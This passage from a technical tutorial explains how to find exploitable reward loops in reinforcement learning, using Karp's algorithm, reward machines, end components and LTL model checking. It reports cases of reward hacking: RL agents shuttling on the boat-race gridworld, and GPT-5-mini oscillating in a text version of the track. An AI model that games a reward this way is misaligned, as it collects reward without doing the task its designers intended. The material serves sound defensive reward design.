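Subtracting the best average from every reward shows why the formula works. After the subtraction, no loop has a positive total, and at least one totals exactly zero. Righini, in *The minimum mean cycle problem*, notes that every walk consists of a path and possibly some cycles. Cutting the cycles out of a walk of n moves can't lower its total, so some shorter walk to the same state has at least as high a total, and the smallest quotient for that state is at most zero. A best walk to a state on the zero-total loop, followed by laps of the loop, is still a best walk to every state it passes through. The smallest quotient is therefore exactly zero for the state this walk reaches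 after n moves. Adding the average back raises both sides of the formula equally, so the formula also holds for the original rewards.

The n-move walk that gives the best value must repeat a state, and any loop on it has the highest average reward. Karp's algorithm also takes time proportional to n × m. *Approximating the minimum cycle mean* cites a faster method by Orlin and Ahuja for whole-number rewards.

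Neither algorithm accounts for discounting. When γ is close to 1, a loop's value is roughly its average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. The invented 20-step loop averages 1.5 per step, so the estimate is 1,500 at γ = 0.999 (the exact value is 1,484) and 150 at γ = 0.99 (the exact value is 135). At γ = 0.95, the estimate is 30, nearly twice the exact value of 16.8.

For an exact answer, a program can fill in a similar table using discounted rewards. For each starting state and each length L up to n, it finds the highest total for a walk that returns to its start after L moves, then divides that total by 1 − γᴸ. Repeating this for every state multiplies the running time by n. In the lagoon at γ = 0.9, counting the first move's reward in full, the three-step loop from the fork is worth 2.9/0.271, or about 10.7, compared with 10 for the finish. At γ = 0.8, the loop is worth only about 5.7.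 For undiscounted episodes of H steps, extending Karp's table to row H gives the highest total reward any agent could earn.

### The boat race gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a version of CoastRunners small enough for an exact search. The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall, with four corners and an arrow tile between each adjacent pair. In the source code, DeepMind's *ai_safety_gridworlds*, each step gives a reward of −1, and entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow adds 3. The net reward is therefore 2 for each clockwise step onto an arrow tile and −1 for every other step. A score hidden from the agent counts clockwise steps minus anticlockwise ones.

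A full lap takes eight steps and earns 4. Stepping onto an arrow tile and back again takes two steps and earns 1. Both average 0.5 per step, and Karp's algorithm confirms that no loop has a higher average. Starting from a corner, the two behaviours earn the same sequence of rewards (2, −1, 2, −1 and so on), so their returns are equal for any discount factor or episode length. Over the standard 100 steps, both earn 50, but the hidden score is 100 for the laps and 0 for stepping back and forth.

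By the strict definition, this loop is not exploitable, because repeating it earns only as much reward as the intended task. But the reward still gives the agent no reason to race instead, so a check should also report ties. Karp's algorithm returns only one best loop, so if it returns the lap, the reward will pass a check that uses only that result.

A program can find the ties by subtracting 0.5 from every reward, calculating the best total for each cell with Bellman–Ford, and keeping only the moves that achieve those totals. Every loop made of these moves ties for the best average. The five loops here are the lap and a shuttle at each of the four arrow tiles. An optimal deterministic policy can either continue or turn back at each arrow tile, so there are 16 such policies, and only one completes laps.

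Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to move back and forth instead of racing. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that agents trained on this reward alone find the exploit on their own. The experimenters got agents to race by training them on the hidden score.

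In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several language models a text version of this track, with 50-step episodes and no description of the goal or the rewards. In one recorded run, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells from step 36 onwards, even though its written reasoning included a description of the oscillation. GPT-5-mini's average reward over all its runs was 9.43, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 24.07.

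Çağatan and Zhao list the highest possible reward as about 50, but that figure is for 100 steps. The maximum for 50 steps is 25, so the model that raced earned nearly all the available reward, and GPT-5-mini earned less than half. GPT-5-mini's shuttling was a poor way to collect reward overall, and no one could have predicted it from the graph.

Leike and colleagues attribute the fault to a reward that is not "potential shaped". Making it potential shaped would remove the gain from shuttling, but because this is the task reward, it would also remove the incentive to race. A better repair is to give a reward of 1 for each clockwise step and −1 for each anticlockwise step. This reward failed the tree test in the ring of six rooms because a full lap has a positive total, but on a race track the designer wants laps to be rewarded.

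### What a search of the real game would have needed

Searching CoastRunners for loops would have needed a state graph, which OpenAI did not have. It trained its agent through a platform described in its *Universe* (2016). Agents on the platform saw the screen's pixels and used a virtual keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's internal workings. For Flash games, even the reward came from a neural network that read the score off the screen. A single image also leaves out things that affect what happens next, such as the boat's speed and the state of targets outside the picture.

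The graph would also have had to account for targets reappearing. If the model removes a target for good when the boat hits it, the boat can never return to its earlier state, and the search finds no positive loop. If the model records only the boat's position, it counts the target on every pass, however soon the boat comes back. The correct model includes a timer for each target.

Timers make the graph much larger. Suppose each of the three targets is either standing or between 1 and 20 steps from reappearing. That gives 21³ = 9,261 combinations. Even a crude model with 1,000 combinations of position, heading and speed would then have about 9.3 million states. With five actions in each state, n × m is about 4 × 10¹⁴. The other boats would add more states. If they moved at random, the search would also have to handle loops with random transitions, which the delivery robot's case covers.

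Whether a loop is exploitable can depend on how long its targets take to reappear. In the invented example at γ = 0.999, lengthening the lap from 20 steps to 100 cuts the loop's value from 1,484 to about 285, well below the 905 for finishing. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gives experimental evidence of a similar effect. In its grid task with a key and a door, agents earn reward by satisfying needs that grow back, including a need to grasp objects. When the growth rate was 1/640 or 1/160, none of 20 training runs ended with the agent repeatedly picking up and dropping objects for reward. The count rose to 4 of 20 at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40, and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The difference between 1/60 and 1/40 could be due to chance, but the difference between 1/40 and 1/30 was statistically significant.

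Someone who knew that the targets reappeared could have done a rougher check without a graph. They could have played the game for a few minutes, timed a lap of the lagoon, counted its points and compared the total with the points from a normal race. The goodhart tool, described in a later section, has a rule for rewards that respawn, but the user still has to know that they do.

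## A delivery robot's reward machine: searching a task automaton for loops

The boat's loop was hard to find in advance because nobody had a graph of the game. But designers sometimes create part of the graph when they write the reward. A reward machine, the automaton that reads events and gives a reward on each transition, is a small graph, so a program can search it for loops before anyone has modelled the environment.

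### A point for picking up the coffee

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from the remark that somebody has to program every reward function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. They define a simple reward machine over a set of propositions, which are facts that are either true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at the office". The machine has four parts:

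- a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state
- a set of terminal states, which end the task
- a transition function, which takes the current state and the propositions that are now true, and gives the next state
- a reward function, which takes the same two inputs and gives a number.

A labelling function connects the machine to the environment. After each step it looks at what happened and reports which propositions are true.

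Here is a machine for a robot that delivers coffee from a kitchen counter to an office.

| From | Event | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | picks up coffee | carrying | 1 |
| carrying | puts it back | empty | 0 |
| carrying | delivers it | done | 10 |

Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged and gives no reward. Arriving at the office gives a reward of 10 if the robot has coffee and 0 if it doesn't, so the reward depends on what the robot did earlier, which the machine's state records.

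Toro Icarte and colleagues use a similar coffee task that gives a reward of 1 for the delivery and nothing before it, so their machine has no loop to exploit. Here the designer has added a point for the pickup, because a robot that moves at random will rarely deliver anything. This creates a loop in which the robot can pick up the coffee, put it back and pick it up again, gaining 1 point per lap.

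Repeating this lap forever is worth 5.26 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99, the same as juggling was for the dirt robot. Delivering the coffee d steps after picking it up is worth 1 + 10γᵈ. At γ = 0.9, delivery is worth less than the loop if the office is nine or more steps away. At γ = 0.99, it is always worth less, because a delivery never returns more than 11.

The obvious fix is to give a reward of −1 for putting the coffee back, so that the rewards in a lap sum to zero. With discounting, a lap still gains a small amount, 1 − γ, because the penalty comes a step after the reward. Repeating the lap forever yields a discounted total of 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.5, which is less than the robot gets from a single pickup.

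### Searching the machine on its own

A program searches the machine by treating each state as a node and each transition as an arrow labelled with its reward, then running Bellman–Ford. It finds the loop in the original machine and no positive loop in the repaired one. With the repaired machine, therefore, no robot in any building can earn more than 11 points in an episode, before discounting.

The proof reuses a step from the argument for Karp's algorithm. Every run in the environment traces a walk through the machine. Removing the loops from that walk can't lower its total, since no loop has a positive total, and it leaves a path that visits no state twice. The best such path picks up the coffee and delivers it for 11 points, so no run can earn more than 11. This holds for any floor plan, probabilities or policy. It also holds with discounting, because a discounted return is a weighted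 average of the running totals after each step, and none of those exceeds 11.

Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the reward machine itself as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any event. They calculate the value of each state and use the values for potential-based shaping, but the same calculation would also expose an exploitable loop. For the original coffee reward machine at γ = 0.99, it gives the "carrying" state a value of about 49.8, although delivering from there earns a reward of only 10. The calculation assumes that every event takes one step, so it ignores the distance to the office.

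The search can raise false alarms because it leaves out the environment and assumes that any combination of propositions can occur. The example office of Toro Icarte and colleagues has eight marked locations with one proposition each, which makes 256 combinations. At most nine of these can occur, because the agent can only be in one place at a time. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces the propositions with formulas about the raw state, such as a limit on the robot's coordinates. Before the search begins, a solver could then delete every transition whose formula no state satisfies.

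Toro Icarte and colleagues also define a more general machine, in which each state has a reward function over the environment's states and actions. Anyone searching that machine alone would have to assume that each function returns its largest possible reward, which would raise more false alarms.

### Searching the machine and the building together

The robot may be unable to carry out a loop that exists in the reward machine, for example if the counter has a hatch that hands out cups but doesn't take them back. To check, a program builds the product of the environment and the machine, in which each state pairs an environment state with a machine state. When the robot moves from s to s′, the labelling function gives the propositions for that move, and the machine steps from u to u′. The product therefore moves from (s, u) to (s′, u′), with the same probability as the robot's move in the environment.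 Toro Icarte and colleagues note that every policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original task, so analysing the product loses nothing.

In a building with a kitchen, a hall and an office, the product has six states in which the task is still running. With an open counter, the search finds a loop between (kitchen, empty) and (kitchen, carrying). The hatch removes this loop because no move leads from "carrying" back to "empty".

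A search of the product can find no positive loops and still miss an exploit. Suppose the counter takes cups back but staff throw them away, and the kitchen starts the day with 20 cups. The environment state now includes the number of cups left, so the product has no loops through a pickup, just as the boat's graph has no loop through a target that never reappears. The robot can still pick up all 20 cups, put 19 back and deliver the last one, earning 30 points instead of 11. A designer should therefore also calculate the highest total in the product and compare it with what the intended behaviour earns. A positive loop that appears in the machine but not in the product is a good reason to do this.

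### Coffee that spills

Random events can make the repaired machine exploitable again. Suppose the coffee spills with probability 0.5 at each step the robot waits with a cup in its gripper, and the designer has added a transition from "carrying" back to "empty" for spills. The transition has no penalty because a spill is an accident. The robot can now pick up a cup, wait for it to spill and pick up another. Each loop earns 1 point and takes three steps on average, one for the pickup and two for waiting, so the robot can earn an average of 1/3 point per step indefinitely.

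Bellman–Ford would find this loop, since picking up and spilling total +1. But when outcomes are random, a positive loop in the graph doesn't prove that the robot can gain reward on average. Suppose half of all spills break the cup, and the machine subtracts 3 points for a broken cup. The graph still has a positive loop through the spills that break nothing, but the robot can't choose those spills, so it loses half a point per lap on average.

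The search should examine end components. An end component is a set of states, with a selection of actions for each, where the selected actions never lead out of the set and let the robot get from any state in it to any other. For the spilling robot, "empty" and "carrying" form an end component with the actions of picking up, waiting and putting back. Delivering is excluded because it leads out of those two states. *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2018) builds on the fact that, under any policy, the states and actions that a run keeps returning to form an end component with probability 1. If the robot can collect reward without limit, it must therefore do so inside an end component.

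They classify end components by what a policy can do to the running total. The table applies their terms to four ways of staying in the kitchen.

| Behaviour | Average per lap | Average per step | Running total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for spills, breakages free | 1 | 1/3 | grows without limit | pumping |
| Wait for spills, 2 per breakage | 0 | 0 | swings ever further both ways | gambling |
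| Wait for spills, 3 per breakage | −1/2 | −1/6 | falls without limit | negatively weight-divergent |
| Put the cup back, −1 | 0 | 0 | stays between 0 and 1 | zero |

An end component is pumping if some policy makes the total reward grow to infinity with probability 1. Baier and colleagues prove that such a policy exists exactly when the highest expected average reward per step is positive, and that a deterministic policy without memory is then enough. Linear programming finds that average in time polynomial in the model's size.

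For the robot with free breakages, the program has one unknown for each action, the long-run share of steps the robot spends on it. It maximises

share(pick up) − share(put back)

under the condition that

share(pick up) = share(put back) + ½ × share(wait),

with shares that are at least zero and add up to 1. The condition says that the robot leaves "empty" as often as it returns there. The best solution spends a third of the steps picking up, two thirds waiting and none putting back, which gives the average of 1/3.

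Penalizing spills as well would remove the gain, but it would also punish the robot for accidents during a genuine delivery. A better repair is to add a state, "empty, already rewarded", that records the first pickup. The machine enters this state when the robot puts the coffee back or spills it, and another pickup from there earns nothing. Every loop in the repaired machine has a total reward of zero, whatever the probability of a spill, so the limit of 11 points holds again in every building.

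### When the average is exactly zero

With a penalty of 2 per breakage, each lap gains or loses 1 point with equal probability. The average gain is zero, so a check for pumping does not flag the loop. A robot that can see its running total can still exploit the loop by waiting for spills until the total reaches 1,000, then delivering the coffee. It succeeds with probability 1 because a random walk of this kind eventually reaches any level. Baier and colleagues give a similar example and note that no policy with finite memory can do this for every level.

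This hardly matters for most training runs, because the expected time to reach even the first extra point is infinite, and a discount factor or a limit on episode length removes the advantage. It does matter for an undiscounted task with no time limit, where the highest expected total on reaching the goal is finite only if no reachable end component is pumping or gambling.

The linear program alone can miss a gamble, because putting the cup back also averages zero and the program may return that policy instead. If the best average is zero and the policy found settles into a set where every loop totals zero, the algorithm of Baier and colleagues replaces that set's loop with one-way moves that keep the same totals, then searches again. Each round reduces the number of state-action pairs by one, so the search takes polynomial time.

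Deciding in general whether an end component has a deterministic, memoryless gambling policy is NP-complete, but a designer never needs to solve the general problem. If the highest average is positive, the check has already found a pumping component. If it is negative, no policy can gamble. If it is exactly zero, the polynomial-time algorithm applies.

Questions about a guaranteed amount are harder, for example whether some policy guarantees at least 50 points at delivery. In 2018, Baier and colleagues showed that such questions are at least as hard as mean-payoff games, in which two players move a token around a graph and one tries to raise the average reward while the other tries to lower it. Nobody then knew a polynomial-time algorithm for those games, but a search for loops doesn't need one.

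### Large products and wrong probabilities

A polynomial-time search can still be impractical if the product is very large. The standard office grid has 108 cells, and a machine for fetching coffee and mail in either order needs four states before the end, which makes 432 pairs. A machine that remembers which of ten errands the robot has done needs 1,024 states, which makes about 110,000 pairs. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) gives an idea of what verification software can handle. It extended Storm, a program for analysing MDPs, and handled models with tens of thousands of states on a harder problem with several objectives at once. Many of those models had more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, too many to try one by one. Nobody can list the product for a robot arm with continuous positions, so the search has to use the machine alone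 or a simplified environment.

The probabilities may also be wrong, and a small error can change the result of the loop check. For example, a designer might check the repaired machine, with no penalty for spills, using an environment model in which spills never happen. In that model the highest average reward is zero, the total is bounded, and the check passes. But if a waiting robot actually has a 1% chance of spilling its coffee at each step, a lap takes 101 steps on average, and the robot can earn about 0.01 per step forever, so the total is unbounded.

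How much this matters depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the slow spilling loop is worth about 2 in all, less than a delivery to an office 100 steps away. At γ = 0.9999 it is worth about 100. The error bound from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* can also be turned round, to find the discount factors at which a given model is good enough. If the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability for any move, the disagreement stays within a tolerance of ε, for rewards between 0 and 1, provided that 1/(1 − γ) is at most

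½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The paper calls this the safe horizon. The repaired coffee machine gives rewards between −1 and 10, a range of 11, so tolerating an error of 1 point means setting ε to 1/11. With δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is about 3.6 steps, or a γ of about 0.72. Hardly anyone would train a delivery robot with such a low discount factor. The formula covers the worst environment with an error of that size. The robot's kitchen is much milder, but a designer who wants a guarantee based only on the size of the error has to use the worst-case horizon.

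Safe proxy rewards can exist when the agent is restricted to a finite set of policies, but that restriction doesn't solve the problem here. The paper on world models gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for environment models.

A more cautious search ignores the probabilities and treats every random outcome as a move the robot can choose. If it finds no positive loop, no set of probabilities can make the total unbounded. However, it raises a false alarm for the kitchen where the penalty for a breakage is 3. It also depends on the designer listing every possible outcome, and the designer in this example left out spills. Searching the machine alone would have caught the mistake, because the penalty-free transition for spills was in the table.

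### Faulty sensors and loops that belong there

The labelling function can also be wrong. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) notes that most earlier methods for learning reward machines from experience assume perfect event detection, which real sensors rarely provide. Its method keeps a probability for each machine state instead of a single current state, which helps the agent cope with errors. But there are infinitely many possible combinations of probabilities, so a finite product no longer describes what the agent is doing.

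Suppose a camera detects whether the robot's gripper holds a cup, and at each step it has a 0.05 probability of missing the cup, then detects it again one step later. The machine with free spills registers this as a spill followed by a new pickup. On average, a robot that stands still with a full cup then earns 1 point every 21 steps, or 10 points in 210 steps, which equals the reward for a delivery. This loop would not appear in a product built with a perfect labelling function. The machine that rewards a pickup only the first time prevents the loop, because its limit of 11 points holds for every sequence of detected events, even if some detections are wrong. It would still give 10 points for a delivery that the camera detected by mistake.

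Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) tested learned detectors in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*. They trained neural networks on labelled recordings to recognise events such as "the agent has lifted the red box", then trained agents on the rewards that the machines calculated from the networks' outputs. Judged by the true labels, the agents did well on most tasks. In a grid world they completed a three-stop sequence every time, and in a simulated room with drawers they found and lifted a green box about 61% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict each task's reward directly, without a machine. In the room with drawers, agents trained on that network's rewards scored highly by its estimate but close to zero by the true reward. The machine's structure seems to have helped, though Li and colleagues still list ambiguous propositions as a route to reward hacking.

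Their tasks also include loops that the designer wants. One task rewards the agent for visiting a red, a green and a blue triangle in turn, as often as possible, and another for holding up a red box as long as it can. A loop search would flag both. Toro Icarte and colleagues model a never-ending task by giving the machine no terminal states. A checker can infer from this that some loop is intended, but not which one, so the designer has to mark it. The checker can then subtract that loop's average reward from every step, as in the boat race, and report any other loop whose total is then zero or more.

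### Machines written by language models

Designers increasingly have language models write the reward machines. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a description of the task and a picture of the environment. It writes the reward machine, the Python code that detects the machine's events, and an instruction for each state. A second model criticises the draft, and the two repeat this for several rounds, with a person stepping in if necessary. The agent's reward is the environment's own reward for success plus the reward from the machine.

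They state that the added rewards preserve the optimal policy if no loop in the machine has a positive total reward and the final reward is larger than anything the agent can collect without finishing. Discounting weakens this claim, since an agent may still take a detour to collect an intermediate reward sooner. But the condition on loops is the same one that gave the limit of 11 points, and a program can test it in a fraction of a second.

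Creus Castanver and colleagues describe no such program. The critic's instructions are to verify that there are no "unintentional loops" and that the rewards leave no room for hacking, so the check depends on one language model's judgment of another's work. Smaller models wrote a further 1,000 machines, which a language model judged for correctness without human intervention. The researchers leave formal verification to future work.

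People did intervene for three of the seven sets of tasks. In one, the agent had to fetch a key, and the first draft of the machine had no transition for dropping it, so a person asked for one. Adding this transition could have created an exploitable loop. The machine gives a reward of 0.1 for picking up the key, so without a penalty for dropping it, the agent could have collected that reward repeatedly. The finished machine gives a penalty of 0.1 for dropping the key, so the rewards in the loop sum to zero.

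According to the paper, all its machines meet the condition on loops, but the one it prints for Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, does not. That machine gives a reward of 0.20 when the hand comes near the object and 0.40 when the hand grasps it. Losing the grasp subtracts 0.40 and sends the machine back to the start. This cancels the reward for grasping but not the reward for coming near, so each loop gains 0.20. If each event took one step, repeating the loop forever at γ = 0.99 would be worth about 6.9. Going straight through to success would be worth about 2.8, plus the environment's own reward.

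Whether the arm can do this depends on how the code defines the events. It seems possible, since a hand that has just let go of an object is still near it. The paper reports no agent that learned the loop, and in most of the Meta-World tasks agents succeeded more often with the machine's rewards than with the environment's reward alone. A person had already adjusted this machine's rewards because agents were grasping the object without moving it to its goal. Raising the penalty for a lost grasp from 0.40 to 0.60 would remove the positive loop.

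The reward machine printed for a Minecraft-like game, in which the agent gathers wood, stone, iron and a diamond, assigns three of its four rewards to transitions that it doesn't have. An even simpler test would have caught this error. The agents learned the whole sequence anyway, so the code they trained on probably differed from the printed version.

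## A patrol task in temporal logic: checking the goal and the reward made from it

A loop search relies on the designer to mark which loops are intended. The designer can use linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs, to state precisely what should repeat. A program can then check whether any policy meets that goal, and whether a particular reward leads to a policy that does.

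In this example, a robot must keep visiting both A and B and never enter C. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) used this task on a 5 × 5 grid in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, an early attempt to turn LTL goals into rewards.

### The patrol as a formula

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite run. It starts from propositions, such as "the robot is in A", and combines them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and four operators about time:

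- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- F φ ("finally"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ ("globally"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that.

The patrol task is GF A ∧ GF B ∧ G¬C. GF A means that at every step, a visit to A is still to come, so the robot visits A infinitely often. G¬C means that the robot is never in C. A finite recording can show that the robot broke G¬C, but not whether it will keep returning to A.

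In a small example map, the robot starts in A, where it can wait indefinitely. One step takes it to B, and a one-way corridor of eight cells leads from B back to A, so a full lap takes ten steps. A slippery ramp also leads from A to a ledge with a view of both places, and the designer counts every step on the ledge as a visit to both. With probability 0.9, the robot reaches the ledge in one step and can stay there. Otherwise, it slides into C and can't get out.

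Going round the ring satisfies the formula with probability 1, taking the ramp with probability 0.9, and waiting in A with probability 0. Replacing GF with FG changes the task, because FG A means that from some step onwards the robot is always in A. To satisfy FG A ∧ FG B ∧ G¬C, the robot must therefore end up staying in A and B at the same time, which it can do only on the ledge.

### From the formula to an automaton

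To check a run step by step, a program translates the formula into an automaton that reads which propositions are true at each step. This one has three states:

| State | True at this step | Next state | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| needs A | A and B | needs A | yes |
| needs A | A only | needs B | no |
| needs A | not A | needs A | no |
| needs B | B | needs A | yes |
| needs B | not B | needs B | no |
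| any | C | failed | no |
| failed | anything | failed | no |

The row for C takes priority over those above it. The table describes a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. Here that happens exactly when the robot keeps visiting both places and never enters C.

The patrol automaton is deterministic, so each input leads from the current state to exactly one next state. Some formulas, such as FG A, have no deterministic Büchi automaton, because the automaton would have to guess when the robot has arrived in A for good. Unrestricted guessing is a problem in an MDP because the right guess can depend on random events that haven't happened yet. One common solution is a Rabin automaton, which stays deterministic but has a more complicated acceptance rule. It has a list of pairs (G, B) and accepts a run if, for some pair, the run visits G infinitely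 often and B only finitely often. Another common solution is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which may guess only before it enters the part that contains its accepting transitions. The agent makes the guess as an extra action.

### Checking whether the goal can be met

Probabilistic model checking computes the highest probability with which any policy can satisfy the formula. It needs a full model of the environment and has four steps:

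1. Translate the formula into a suitable automaton.
2. Build the product of the environment and the automaton, as for the delivery robot.
3. Find the largest end components of the product, and keep those that contain an accepting transition. A robot inside one can take that transition infinitely often with probability 1.
4. Compute the highest probability of reaching one of these components.

For the last step, let x(s) be the probability for product state s. It is 1 inside the components that step 3 kept and 0 wherever the robot can't reach one. For every other state,

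x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′).

The patrol's product has 12 reachable states. The ring and the ledge are accepting components, but the pit at C isn't. The robot starts on the ring, so its highest probability of meeting the goal is 1. If something blocked the corridor, the robot could only wait or take the ramp, and the equation for the probability x at A would be x = max(x, 0.9). Every number from 0.9 to 1 solves this equation, because waiting leaves the probability unchanged. The correct answer is the smallest solution, 0.9, which a program finds by starting the unknown values at 0 and repeatedly applying their equations.

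A low maximum can reveal a mistake in the formula. With FG in place of GF, the checker would report 0.9 instead of 1, because the only way to succeed is to risk the ramp. If the map placed B inside C, the checker would report 0. A high maximum is less informative, since a formula can also be vacuously true, as the next section explains.

Steps 3 and 4 take time polynomial in the size of the product, but in the worst case the number of states in a deterministic automaton is doubly exponential in the formula's length. Many useful goals need far fewer states. A patrol of n places, for example, needs only n + 1.

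PRISM and Storm are the standard programs for this kind of model checking. Storing a transition explicitly takes about 16 bytes for its probability and destination. A model with 100 million transitions therefore takes about 1.6 GB, so models with tens of millions of states can fit in an ordinary workstation's memory. Both programs can also store a model as a decision diagram, which stores repeated structure only once and sometimes allows much larger models.

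Products in the research on LTL rewards are usually much smaller. Sadigh and colleagues had 150 states for their grid patrol and 11,840 for a pair of traffic lights. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, modelled the same grid with a three-state automaton and found that the maximum probability of satisfying the task is 1. The lack of a suitable model is often a bigger obstacle than the number of states. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, points out that these methods need an explicit, finite model, which designers lack in the open-ended settings where they most want to use learning.

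### A correct formula with a faulty reward

Even if the formula is right, the designer still has to turn it into a reward to train the robot. One option is a reward of 1 for every step spent in A or B. At γ = 0.9, a robot that waits in A forever then earns 10, while one that goes round the ring earns about 2.13. Rewarding only arrivals doesn't solve the problem on a more open map, because the robot can repeatedly step out of A and back in.

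The automaton removes this loop. If the reward is 1 for each accepting transition, a robot that has visited A gets nothing more until it visits B. But now the ring gives a reward on every tenth step, and the ledge gives one on every step:

- ramp: 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9
- ring: 1 + 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9²⁰ + … = 1/(1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 1.54.

The ramp earns more reward than the ring even though it fails a tenth of the time, because the formula only requires the visits to continue forever, while the reward also depends on how frequent they are. Hahn and colleagues make the same point with a policy that scores at every step but fails with probability 0.5. Raising the discount factor doesn't help, because the ramp is worth more for any γ above about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the ramp is worth 90 and the ring about 10.5. Using the average reward per step doesn't help either, since the ramp averages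 0.9 and the ring 0.1.

### Penalties for forbidden states

Sadigh and colleagues built their reward from a Rabin automaton. For each pair (G, B), they defined a separate reward function with a positive reward in G and a negative one in B, and trained a policy on each. Their theorem states that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for some pair, a discount factor close enough to 1 and a large enough penalty make every optimal policy satisfy it with probability 1.

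Hahn and colleagues found two counterexamples. In one, the goal is GF g ∧ G¬b, the patrol with a single place to visit. A deterministic Büchi automaton can express this goal, so the Rabin pair has an empty B and the reward contains no penalty. A safe first action is certain to satisfy the goal, but for some probabilities a risky one gives a higher reward.

A designer could repair the patrol with an equivalent automaton that puts the "failed" state in B. With a penalty of R for each step in C, the ramp is worth 9 − R at γ = 0.9, so any R above about 7.5 makes the ring better. But the penalty has to be large. In their grid experiment, Sadigh and colleagues used rewards of 500 and −500 with γ = 0.98. On the map with the ramp, those settings would make the ramp worth 20,000 and the ring about 2,700. Their grid had no such trap, and they report that training converged to a policy that satisfied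 the formula.

In the other counterexample, no penalty is large enough. A robot on a 2 × 2 grid must settle in one of two good cells and never enter a forbidden third. From the start, the action "go" takes it to one of the good cells at random, so a robot that goes once and then rests always succeeds. But the Rabin automaton has a separate pair for each good cell, and each pair gives reward only for settling in that cell. A robot that lands in the other good cell can expect more reward if it moves on, even though it risks entering the forbidden cell. If both directions are equally likely, the best policy for either reward succeeds with probability 2/3.

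### A small chance of ending the run

Hahn and colleagues' fix uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has no pairs to choose between. They add a final state to the product. Each accepting transition leads to this state with a small probability, 1 − ζ, and otherwise continues as before. The policy is rewarded only for reaching the final state, and the reward is not discounted, so a policy's value is its probability of getting there.

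A robot that keeps taking accepting transitions forever reaches the final state with probability 1, however rare those transitions are. The ring is therefore worth 1 and the ramp 0.9, the same as their probabilities of satisfying the formula. In general, a policy can also reach the final state by taking a few accepting transitions before it fails, so its value may be slightly higher than its probability of satisfying the formula. Hahn and colleagues prove that the best policy for this reward is also best for the formula once ζ is close enough to 1. If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works.

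They trained agents on 21 small models, and a model checker confirmed the learned probability for every one. In one model, the agent can take a route that has many accepting transitions and then fails for certain, or a route that has none at first but succeeds. In theory, any ζ distinguishes the two routes. In training, the algorithm rated them as equally good when ζ was low, and its estimate for the failing route fell to the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

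Without a discount factor, waiting one step in the patrol and then going round the ring is worth 1, the same as setting off at once, so a robot that picks either action when they tie may wait forever. Hahn and colleagues avoid this by choosing at random among tied actions, which gets the robot moving eventually. A learning algorithm whose estimates all start at 1 may also never correct them, because the equations it uses to update them, like x = max(x, 0.9), can have many solutions. Adding an ordinary discount factor brings back the original fault, since with ζ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 the ramp is worth about 0.83 and the ring only 0.54.

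### Two discount factors

In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues solved this by making the discount depend on the state. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. Any other state gives no reward and multiplies later rewards by γ, which is much closer to 1. They prove that a policy's value approaches its probability of satisfying the formula as both factors approach 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0, meaning that γ approaches 1 much faster than γ_B does.

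On the ledge, every state is accepting, so the rewards add up to 1 and the ramp is worth 0.9. For the ring, let v be the value just as the robot reaches an accepting state. Nine ordinary steps separate it from the next one, so

v = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γ⁹ v, which gives v = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γ⁹).

Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. With these values the ring is worth about 0.991 and correctly ranks above the ramp. If both factors were 0.99, the ring would be worth only about 0.105. With γ_B fixed at 0.99, γ has to exceed about 0.99988 for the ring to rank above the ramp.

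They also prove that a threshold always exists beyond which the optimal policy is right, but it depends on the environment, including how close the second-best policy comes to the best. If the ramp succeeded with probability 0.995, their settings would rank it above the ring. This problem didn't arise in their experiments. In one, a robot learned to check on a baby, return to its charger, and fetch an adult if the baby woke up. The formula had six conditions and its automaton had 47 states, which made 940 product states on a grid of 20 cells.

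Voloshin and colleagues proposed a related method, eventual discounting, in 2023. It discounts only at accepting states, so the time between them does not reduce the reward. With a reward of 1 per accepting state and a discount of 0.9, the ring is worth 10 and the ramp 9. But the robot has no reason to hurry, and it gets no reward until it completes its first round.

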